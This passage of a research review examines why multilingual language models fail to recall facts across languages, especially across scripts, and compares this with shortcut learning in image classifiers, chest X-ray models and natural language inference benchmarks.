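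Sharing a few tokens completely was more efficient than sharing a fifth of every token. When the clones shared only the most frequent 2% of tokens, which make up about half of all text, the score was 59.9%. The score depended on how much text the shared tokens covered. One selection of 8% of the vocabulary covered 69% of the text and gave a score of 66.9%, while another selection of the same size covered 47% and gave 51.7%. As in the Othello experiments, a limited number of shared tokens helped the model connect the rest.

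The researchers also gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start and then trained them separately. The score was 78.6%, or 84.6% with identical text. Both are far better than with random starting values, but below the 99% scored by clones that had to share nearly all of each embedding. By the end of training, the similarity between matching embeddings had fallen slightly, to 0.94. Howe and Wingate found no drop in performance with the same kind of start, but they measured loss on ordinary text, which may barely change when a small drift makes rare facts harder to recall. They also used a much lower learning rate and no weight decay, so their embeddings may have moved less.

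### Standard remedies for English and Arabic

Code-switching replaces some words of a training document with their translations, so both languages appear in one context. Gaber and colleagues did this in up to 60% of English and Arabic documents, replacing up to half of the words. They left the documents about invented facts unchanged, since in practice most facts would appear only in ordinary text. The best score was 2.2%.

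They also used contrastive losses and a simpler loss that pulls representations of matching passages together. The highest score was 2.5%. To find matching passages, they cut each document and its translation into the same number of pieces and paired the pieces by position. Many pairs probably didn't correspond exactly, so these results are weak evidence against alignment methods in general.

Code-switching did work for clones. With 60% of documents mixed, the score was 71.8%, and the embeddings of matching tokens became similar. Each token in a clone has an exact counterpart and the grammar never changes, so text can be substituted word by word without error. Between English and Arabic, a word's dictionary translation may have the wrong sense or form for the sentence it is placed in.

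### Word-wise translation

If separate tokens cause the failure, one solution is to write both languages with the same tokens. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. The Arabic for "The small boy used a dictionary" becomes "used the boy the small dictionary". They had a language model compile a dictionary of 11 million Arabic word forms, which covers 99.7% of the words in running text, and they transliterated the rest letter by letter.

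The model never processes Arabic script, so the conversion has to be reversible for users to still read and write Arabic. When several Arabic words have the same English translation, the extra ones get a number, as in "dog" and "dog1".

| Languages and model size | Score with ordinary script | Score with word-wise translation | English perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic, 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% | 19.53 → 18.74 |
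| English–Arabic, 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% | 8.45 → 8.39 |
| English–Russian, 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% | 18.99 → 18.36 |

In the small English–Arabic model, a thousand exposures in converted Arabic raised accuracy on English questions by 8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 before the conversion. The transfer score was 17.9% from Arabic to English and 7.3% from English to Arabic. Gaber and colleagues attribute this difference to the vocabulary, since every token of the converted Arabic also occurs in English, but many English tokens never occur in the converted Arabic.

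These gains are real, but 12.6% probably overstates how useful an exposure in the other language is. Accuracy rises so fast at first that a handful of English documents could also produce a gain of eight percentage points. On the logarithmic curve, the score with word-wise translation is only 0.49%, about three times the score without it.

Converted text takes about 30% more tokens in Arabic and about 23% more in Russian, which makes the models slower to run. The added numbers account for all of the increase in Russian and less than half of it in Arabic. With a fixed number of tokens, the small English–Arabic model was trained on about 23% fewer Arabic documents, which made its predictions of Arabic text less than 0.5% worse. The 7-billion-parameter model's predictions were 1.1% worse.

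The model also can't tell from a token whether it is writing English or converted Arabic, so users have to choose one output language in advance and the model can't mix the two. A softer version avoids this by giving the converted Arabic its own tokens, which share most of their embedding with the English ones. The score was 9.6% with 90% of the embedding shared and 10.5% with 99%, but only 1.7% with 50%, which had been enough for clones. The researchers haven't tested how well the softer version mixes languages in its output.

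### Does the two-factor explanation hold?

Blum and colleagues attribute separation to how informative and how extractable the language is. Clones with identical text are a good test of informativeness because the language carries no information about the content, and the invented facts appear equally often in both clones overall. The score was still about zero, so knowledge can stay separate even when the language is uninformative about the facts.

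The explanation could still hold if we count tokens instead of facts. Each clone uses only its own half of the vocabulary, so with two equal clones, knowing the language removes one bit of uncertainty about every next token the model has to predict. That is a strong reason to keep track of the language. In the artificial languages of Blum and colleagues, the answers had the same tokens in both languages, so the language could help predict them only if it carried information about their content.

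This broader version does not fit all the results. With a 90/10 split, knowing the language saves only 0.47 bits per token on average, and the clones did share more. But with ten equal clones it saves 3.3 bits, and they also shared more than two equal clones did. Clones that had 99.9% of each embedding in common shared nearly everything, although knowing the language was just as useful. Their language feature was very small, since only one of the 960 numbers in each embedding could differ. This result resembles the regression in which shrinking the language feature restored transfer, and supports the view that the space the feature takes up in the representation matters more than whether the model can use it.

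The other factor, extractability, should matter less if both languages use the same tokens, since a single token then reveals less about the language. Gaber and colleagues created three such cases in which the shared tokens did not have the same meaning:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| Arabic transliterated into Latin letters | −0.3% |
| Arabic converted with a randomly shuffled dictionary | 3.0% |
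| Two English clones with one vocabulary, but different meanings for each token | −2.6% |

None of them helped much. A shuffled dictionary for Russian gave 3.6%, compared with 23.3% for the correct one. Gaber and colleagues conclude that languages need to share the meanings of tokens, not just the tokens themselves. This may also explain why transliteration has mainly helped related languages, which have many similar words with similar meanings.

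These cases are imperfect tests of extractability, however. The language can still be identified from a few words together, and nobody measured how easily the models detected it. When a token means different things in two languages, the model also has to identify the language to interpret the token, which further favors keeping the languages separate. Blum and colleagues, by contrast, wrote both sets of templates in lower case, which made the language harder to detect without giving names or cities conflicting meanings, and transfer improved.

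Their experiments also show that some shared meaning is not enough for full transfer. The two languages shared names and answers, but the worst models recalled only 40% of the facts in the other language, presumably because the words for the type of fact still differed. This is still far more transfer than there was between two clones, possibly because of the shared tokens.

Differences in grammar and errors in the dictionary may explain more of the gap that remains after word-wise translation than invented names do. The dictionary presumably lacks most invented names, so a name such as "Arqous" would still be spelled differently in English and converted Arabic, which could also contribute to the gap. But the score was only 8.7% for invented facts about people with common names, which a dictionary is more likely to contain. Those measurements are noisier, but they give no sign that matching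 the names would close the gap.

Sharing tokens can hurt a model that is short of capacity. Howe and Wingate trained small models on invented biographies and on questions and answers about the same people. A model that saw only the biographies completed 83.8% of the facts in them. When it also saw the questions and answers, this fell to 51.5% if the two formats used separate tokens and to 18.8% if they used the same ones. Accuracy on the questions stayed near 100%, so the model seems to have learned the easier format at the expense of the other.

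Shared tokens are not strictly necessary either. Clones with a 90/10 split became more aligned without shared tokens, and code-switching let clones share facts even though each kept its own vocabulary. The claim that separate tokens are a fundamental barrier therefore fits balanced training on ordinary text but is too strong as a general rule.

The simplest explanation that fits both sets of experiments is that a model first needs a way to discover which parts of two languages correspond, such as shared words, mixed sentences or a dominant language. How informative and extractable the language is then affects how fully the model uses the correspondence. An experiment with clones that share only their names and answers would test this directly, because it would recreate Blum and colleagues' conditions in ordinary English.

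Among real languages, better tokenizers have not removed the difference between language pairs that share a script and pairs that don't. In von Rad and colleagues' models, adding English text helped French, made little difference to German, and hurt Arabic and Chinese with all four tokenizers. These tokenizers split each language into better pieces but did not give Arabic and English words with the same meaning a common token, so the result is compatible with Gaber and colleagues' result. Because there were only two language pairs of each kind, the comparison can't show whether the script or some other difference between the languages is responsible.

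## What large multilingual models show

Blum and colleagues base their explanation on small models trained on artificial text. Researchers can't easily vary how informative or extractable a language is in models trained on natural text, but they can test what the explanation implies. If the explanation is right, facts should transfer worst between languages that are easy to tell apart, especially those with different scripts, and a model's wrong answers should tend to be answers common in the language of the question.

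### Facts from a single Wikipedia

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia to estimate which facts a model's training data contained in only one language. For each of 12 languages, they sampled 100 articles with no equivalent in the other 11 Wikipedias. One was the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German. A language model wrote a question and answer from each article, and human annotators discarded the unsuitable ones, including those about general knowledge. Translating the remaining 384 questions into the other 11 languages brought the total to 4,608.

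The overall score is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language and the language of the question. The transfer score is the same share among only the questions that the model answers correctly in the source language.

| Model | Overall | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
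| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Both scores seem to count the source language as one of the 12 target languages. If so, a model that transferred nothing would still have a transfer score of about 8%. The scores may also be too high because a fact can appear in English text without having an English Wikipedia article.

Larger models mainly knew more facts in the source language. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but increasing the size another fivefold raised it by only about 7 percentage points. The overall score kept rising.

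*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.3% overall, GPT-5 50.9% and DeepSeek-R1 23.7%. The best models therefore still failed on about half of the questions, although some of these failures were in the source language too.

### A barrier between scripts

Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts tested in Japanese to 100% for German facts tested in Indonesian. The 100% score is based on at most 16 questions, but overall, facts clearly transferred well among the languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the others. Facts also transferred relatively well between Chinese and Japanese, which have many characters in common.

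Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tried to separate the effect of script from that of language. They tested five models that write out their reasoning before answering on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, the latter a set of questions about local knowledge in 31 languages. They used a linear regression to predict whether an answer was correct. The predictors were the model, the source language, how well the model understood written text in the question's language, and whether the question's language and the source language were identical, shared a script or belonged to the same family.

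When the question was in the same script as the source language, the models were 12.1 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on ECLeKTic and 13.3 points more likely on MultiLoKo. A shared language family made no statistically significant difference, and neither did asking in the source language. According to this regression, a Spanish fact is about as accessible in Indonesian as in Spanish, after adjusting for the model's weaker Indonesian.

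Part of the script effect may come from ambiguity in the translated questions, since rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script. To test the role of names, Bandarkar and colleagues started three models' reasoning with the key name in its original language. Compared with a similar opening that left out the name, this raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points on the rest. The average gap between the two groups shrank from 6.5 to 5.0 points.

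Names had a much larger effect in a similar experiment by Piratla and colleagues. Putting the original names into the translated questions removed 60% to 70% of the drop in accuracy for Gemini 2.0 models. In both experiments, however, the name also revealed the source language, and knowing the language helps by itself. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0%. The score rose to 75.8% when they also gave the article's title in that language, though a title can itself be the answer, as with Tobias Meister.

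Models transfer information across scripts much better when it is in the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 96.0% when the prompt included the relevant passage in the source language. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process both images and text. The best models kept 98% to 101% of their same-script performance when the examples were in a different script. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a smaller model, kept only 67% in one direction.

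### Shared vocabulary

Blum and colleagues tested whether shared tokens predict consistent answers in four open models: Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. They ran 2,000 sentences, translated into each language, through each model's tokenizer and recorded which tokens each language used. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the sets of tokens for two languages, their overlap is

$$S = \frac{|V_A \cap V_B|}{|V_A \cup V_B|}$$

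Token overlap is the number of tokens two languages share divided by the number of distinct tokens they use in total, so two languages that use 5,000 tokens each and share 1,000 have an overlap of 1,000/9,000, or 0.11. With English as the source language, the correlation between overlap and the consistency of factual answers averaged 0.69 across the models and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. Hebrew had little overlap with English and low consistency, while Indonesian had more overlap and higher consistency.

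The relationship was very different for other source languages. Overlap explained 80% of the variance in accuracy for Italian, 69% for German and 24% for Portuguese, but only 0.2% for Chinese and 0.03% for Japanese. The highest figure, over 99% for French, comes from just 45 data points.

Chinese and Japanese share few tokens with any other language in the study, so token overlap varies little between languages and can't explain much. Korean and Hebrew also have their own scripts, yet overlap explained 46% of the variation for Korean and 31% for Hebrew. Something else must determine which languages can use facts from Chinese and Japanese.

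Even a strong correlation would not show why token overlap helps, because shared tokens have more than one effect. They make two languages harder to tell apart, which the shortcut explanation depends on, but they also give names and related words a common form. In Gaber and colleagues' experiments, shared tokens helped only when they had the same meaning in both languages.

### How facts and translation develop during training

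OLMo-7B is a mostly English model with public training data, so researchers can count how often a fact appears in it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's checkpoints on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact and language, the researchers counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". At the last checkpoint, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of recall. The correlation had already reached 0.95 after about 125 billion of the 1.7 trillion training tokens.

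This suggests that many failures happen because the model saw the fact too rarely in that language. But it doesn't explain why reading the fact in English wasn't enough. If facts transferred freely between languages, the number of Greek documents would hardly matter.

A rule that predicted recall from frequency alone was right for 84% of facts in Greek and 83% in Arabic, but only 64% in French and 60% in Spanish. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to transfer from English, which lets the model recall facts that are rare in French or Spanish. The counts are also less accurate for these languages, because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French documents. Liu and colleagues checked for this problem and concluded that it did not affect their main findings. Transfer was limited and occurred mostly for types of fact that involve names.

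Progress during training also differed by script. Accuracy levelled off very early in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and early in Greek, even though Greek is related to English. Accuracy kept improving in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet.

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) followed the early stages of training more closely in *Copy First, Translate Later*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, with English making up half of the text and no deliberately added parallel data. They saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens and tested how well each could translate single words.

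At first the model mostly copied words from the prompt. It learned to translate words that were identical in both languages first, then words that shared some tokens, then words that shared none. Shared tokens could also cause errors. When asked for the French equivalent of the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), the model answered "irréparable". It began to translate words that shared no tokens after about 11 billion tokens of training, and by the end its average accuracy was 32.1%.

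So a model can learn which words correspond without shared tokens or deliberate translations, though it takes longer, and the training text did contain a few translations by chance. This fits earlier work that both papers cite. Blum and colleagues cite Conneau and colleagues (2020) for the finding that pretrained models develop structure common to several languages, and Riemenschneider and Frank cite Artetxe and colleagues (2020) among studies that dispute the importance of shared word pieces. However, translating a common word is easier than recalling a rare fact, because common words appear far more often in training text.

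### Partly shared, partly separate

Riemenschneider and Frank trained probes to identify a text's language from each layer of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. Early in training, the probes did well on every layer. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also dropped in the middle layers, but it remained high in the last ones.

The researchers then looked for neurons that responded to a particular concept, such as earthquakes, in each language. By the end of training, any two languages shared on average about a sixth of their 500 most selective neurons. The researchers also switched on the neurons they had identified from Spanish sentences. Early in training, this made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish, but later it mostly wrote about them in English. Languages with the same script tended to have more similar neurons, with exceptions such as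 Tamil and Telugu, which are related but use different scripts.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) examines factual recall by copying representations from one prompt into the processing of another. Representations of the subject and of the type of fact worked across languages. In models that generate text from left to right, information about the type of fact reached the last token of the prompt before information about the language did. The final step, extracting the answer, depended on the language. A question can therefore activate shared representations of Maria and of birthplaces, and the model can still fail to produce "Athens" in English.

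Large models may separate languages more than small ones. Lim and colleagues, who linked inconsistent answers to separate subspaces for each language, applied the output layer of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models to the models' intermediate layers. This shows which words each layer's representation is closest to. In the middle layers of the smaller models, representations were closer to the English answer than to the answer in the prompt's language. In the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, they were closer to the answer in the prompt's language from layer 22 on.

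In general, the less a model relied on English-like representations for a language, the fewer correct answers carried over to that language from others. This relationship was weaker in the larger models, perhaps because they have room to store more knowledge separately in each language. Shifting the activations towards English improved the smaller models' answers, so the relationship is probably at least partly causal. But the tests used multiple-choice questions on reading, reasoning and general knowledge, so they don't isolate recall of rare facts.

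### Stored but not recalled

A model may have stored a fact in a form that the question fails to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text from the original passage. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the strongest models had stored but could not recall directly.

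The questions varied in wording and direction (where a band first played, or which band first played there), but not in language. Applying the result across languages is therefore an inference, though one of the hints in ECLeKTic supports it. That hint names the source language, which doesn't give away the answer, so a model that fails without the hint but answers correctly with it had probably stored the fact already.

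This is largely compatible with the shortcut account. A model could fail to retrieve a stored fact when asked in another language because the question's representation is too different from the one in training. But rare facts and reversed questions cause similar failures within a single language, so the language feature can't be the only reason for poor recall. Reasoning doesn't remove the problem, since the models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested almost always reasoned in English and still did worse across scripts. Fine-tuning two of them to consider a name's possible original spelling brought only modest gains.

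Piratla and colleagues propose instead that a model usually ranks the same answer first in both languages but gives it a lower probability in one. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and, in Greek, the correct one scores 4 points higher than each of the others. The model then chooses it with a probability of $e^4/(e^4+9)$, or 86%. If the lead in English is only 2 points, the probability is 45%. The correct answer is still by far the most likely, so it should win a majority vote over many attempts. If the model ranked a wrong answer first in English, voting would make it give that answer more consistently.

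Researchers asked each question ten times in each language and compared the averages of the answers. On about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, the difference between languages was no larger than the usual difference between correct answers. Models that answered consistently in the source language tended to give the same answer in other languages. This is good evidence that many failures are not caused by a complete barrier between languages, although the averages can also be close when a model guesses in both languages.

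The researchers acknowledge that lower confidence describes the failure more than it explains it. Partly separated representations could produce the lower confidence. For example, if training on a Greek sentence raises the score of "Athens" by 4 points in Greek and only 2 in English, the model will favour the right answer in both languages but give it less often in English.

### How well the shortcut account fits

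The shortcut account predicts the barrier between scripts, because a single Greek letter is enough to identify the language. Languages in BLOOM also separate early and converge later, as they did in the small models.

The shortcut-learning account is compatible with several other findings but did not predict them. Size made little difference to transfer in the small models, but the account does not imply that transfer should level off at 14 billion parameters, or that larger models should do more of their processing in the language of the prompt. It also does not predict the effect of names, which had the same tokens in both artificial languages. Shared tokens and limited capacity explain these findings more directly.

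The lack of a clear barrier between languages that share a script is harder to reconcile with the account. A model can tell Spanish from German within a few words, and Spanish text presumably mentions Spanish cities more often. The language would then be both easy to extract and informative, yet Bandarkar and colleagues found no significant loss between languages with the same script. Blum and colleagues suggest that a shared script delays detection of the language long enough for the model to develop unified representations. This is plausible, but these studies of large models did not measure the delay. Models can also translate between words that share no tokens, so an easily detected language doesn't prevent a model from finding what two languages have in common.

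None of these studies varied how well the language predicts the answer, so the role of informativeness in large models remains untested. Researchers could test it by checking whether wrong answers in English are disproportionately cities that are common in English text. Answers in different languages centre on the same point, which suggests that any such bias is weak on most questions, but Piratla and colleagues did not compare the wrong answers with what is common in each language.

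## Similar failures in image and text classifiers

Researchers have tested whether image and text classifiers make the errors expected from relying on an easily extracted feature, and in several well-studied cases they do. This check is missing for large multilingual models.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and four networks trained on ImageNet classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The pictures combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures, from 16 classes. All four networks had classified every original photograph correctly.

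Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet50's matched the shape. For the other three networks, the share ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Texture helps predict the labels of ImageNet images. A network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still ranked the correct label in its top five for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet50. Texture also repeats across an object's surface, which makes it a large feature as Hermann and colleagues use the term.

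Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture caused the preference for texture by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture can therefore learn to classify by shape, and the preference for texture depends heavily on the training data.

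### Doubts about the texture test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the test favoured texture over shape. The texture often filled the background as well as the object, and it included colour and fragments of outlines. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time from ordinary photographs. When they cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, ResNet50 kept 28% of its original accuracy, while people kept 76%. When they smoothed away fine texture with a filter, ResNet50 kept 80% and people kept 98%. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, and not on texture. A ResNet50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62% after the shuffling. CLIP, a model trained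 to match images with their captions, kept 76%, the same as people.

The comparison is uneven, though, because by the paper's own measures the filter removed about half of the texture, while the shuffling removed more than four fifths of the shape. Removing a feature also tests whether a network can classify images without it, not which feature the network follows when features disagree. A network that follows texture but can fall back on shape would lose little accuracy when the texture is removed, and would still classify the cat as an elephant.

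*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the hybrid pictures are hard to recognise. When networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in about 4% of the pictures and the texture in about 21%. The usual score does not show this because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

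Kim and colleagues replaced the hybrid pictures with separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures. A network's score for each picture is 1 divided by the rank it gives the right class, so ranking it second earns 1/2. Texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the hybrid pictures. But Kim and colleagues chose classes and pictures so that both people and networks could recognise the shapes about as well as the textures, which partly explains a result near one half.

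The original finding still holds for the hybrid pictures, which the networks assigned to the texture's class far more often than people did. But the broader claim that such networks use little besides texture looks wrong. The dispute is partly about what counts as texture, because some of Geirhos and colleagues' "textures" were rows of small objects, such as bottles, which have local shape. Newer models seem to depend less on texture. The versions of CLIP and DINOv2 that Kim and colleagues tested all relied more on shape than on texture.

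### Hospitals and pneumonia

The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (0.5 for guessing).

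The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ranked X-rays only by hospital scored 0.861 on the two hospitals combined. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, so telling the hospitals apart accounted for much of the 0.931.

To test this directly, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between them, while keeping the overall rate at 5%:

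- With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana.
- With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

Making the hospital a stronger predictor of pneumonia raised the classifier's score on X-rays from hospitals in the training data and lowered it on X-rays from other hospitals. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

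The hospital is also very easy to extract. A separate network identified it for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal token in the corner helped but wasn't necessary. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, much as almost any token in a text is enough to identify its language. The hospital also accounted for more variation than pneumonia in the main principal components of the network's representations.

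Later studies found the same problem with other diseases. The models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in microscope images. In one run, a network trained without images from a centre called Asterand misclassified 48 of 256 adenocarcinomas from there. When the researchers added Asterand's squamous cell images to the training data, errors on its adenocarcinomas rose to 198, while errors on its squamous cell carcinomas fell from 149 of 257 to 2. The network had apparently learned to associate Asterand's images with squamous cell carcinoma. Across three network designs and several target centres, the average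 error rate on the cancer type missing from the target centre's training images rose every time, by 7 to 57 percentage points.

Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every medical shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and *SHORTKIT-ML* lists drains among the documented shortcuts for diagnosing the condition. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that detects the drain could do well at any hospital and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

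### Inference from half of the input

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid online workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task can't be solved properly without the premise, but the classifier correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

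The workers had also taken shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "no". To write a sentence that followed from it, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses they added a detail or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose example for entailment turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" became indicators of entailment.

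Models that saw both the premise and the hypothesis also benefited from these patterns. Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. The best of three models they tested was 93.4% accurate on the first group in SNLI and 72.7% on the second. The gap may overstate how much the model relied on telltale words, since pairs without such words may also be harder for other reasons.

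The problem extends beyond these two datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues used the hypothesis alone to predict labels more accurately than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. But a dataset can contain telltale words without a given model using them. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that three transformers trained on complete pairs did no better than guessing the most common label when the premise was missing. This result doesn't rule out that the models use telltale words when the premise is present, because a model trained on pairs may react oddly to a missing premise.

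### The word-overlap rule

Another easy rule uses the words of both sentences but ignores their structure. The rule is to answer "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong one when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

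McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. They counted 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI's training data that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it covers. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". These are weak evidence against the rule because a model can handle them with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation, without learning how word order affects meaning.

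HANS is a test built from sentence templates. It covers the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each. Half of the pairs follow the rule and half break it. Four models trained on MultiNLI were tested on HANS, including BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. All four did well on MultiNLI's own test but answered "entailment" for nearly every pair in HANS. On pairs that break the rule, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

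BERT probably had the information it needed, since McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. This resembles the image classifiers that compute the core feature without using it. The model's design also matters. A model that received each sentence as a grammatical tree did better on the narrower rules than two others trained on the same data.

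### Checking a classifier with edited examples

McCoy and colleagues had to guess the rule before they could test for it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the guessing and then check whether a classifier depends on what they find:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that tests whether an example contains the pattern.
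2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. For MultiNLI, this and the removal of duplicates reduced 625 proposals to 10.
3. The researchers check whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but a different label is correct.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, the classifier depends on the pattern.

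BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, depended on six. Removing overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15.0 percentage points on average. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points, so the transformers use telltale words even when they have both sentences.

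The pattern with the strongest link to a label pairs "always" or a similar word in the premise with "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. Neither model passed the test for this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to show a reliable effect.

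For a classifier that judged the sentiment of reviews, the method found no dependence on words such as "stupid" or "superb", but the classifier may still use them. An edit that removes "stupid" and keeps the review negative has to express the criticism in another way, and the classifier presumably responds to that instead.

Of 100 sampled edits, 94 kept the correct label. When an example contains several patterns, the editor removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

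On HANS, ordinarily trained BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa 74.5%, while always answering "entailment" would score 50%. RoBERTa had no such advantage in detecting toxic comments, where both models relied on mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation. The lowest accuracy on any group was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa. Better pretraining may help a model interpret sentence structure without weakening a link between a group's name and a label. Both models are several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current large language models, which usually answer entailment questions without training on MultiNLI.

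### What carries over to multilingual models

| Case | Easy feature | Why it is easy | What it predicts in training | What fails afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Texture | It repeats across the object | The class of the object | Objects with the texture of another class |
| Chest X-rays | Hospital | Most parts of the image reveal it | Whether the label is pneumonia | Diagnosis at a new hospital |
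| Inference, hypothesis only | Telltale words | One word is enough | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Pairs in which the word suggests the wrong label |
| Inference, both sentences | Word overlap | It doesn't require word order | Entailment | Pairs with the same words but different meanings |
| Multilingual text | Language | Almost any token reveals it | Which words and answers are likely | Recall of a fact in a language the model hasn't seen it in |

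In the first four cases, the classifier gives the answer associated with the easy feature. Multilingual models can answer correctly in each language but still fail to transfer what they learn in one language to another.

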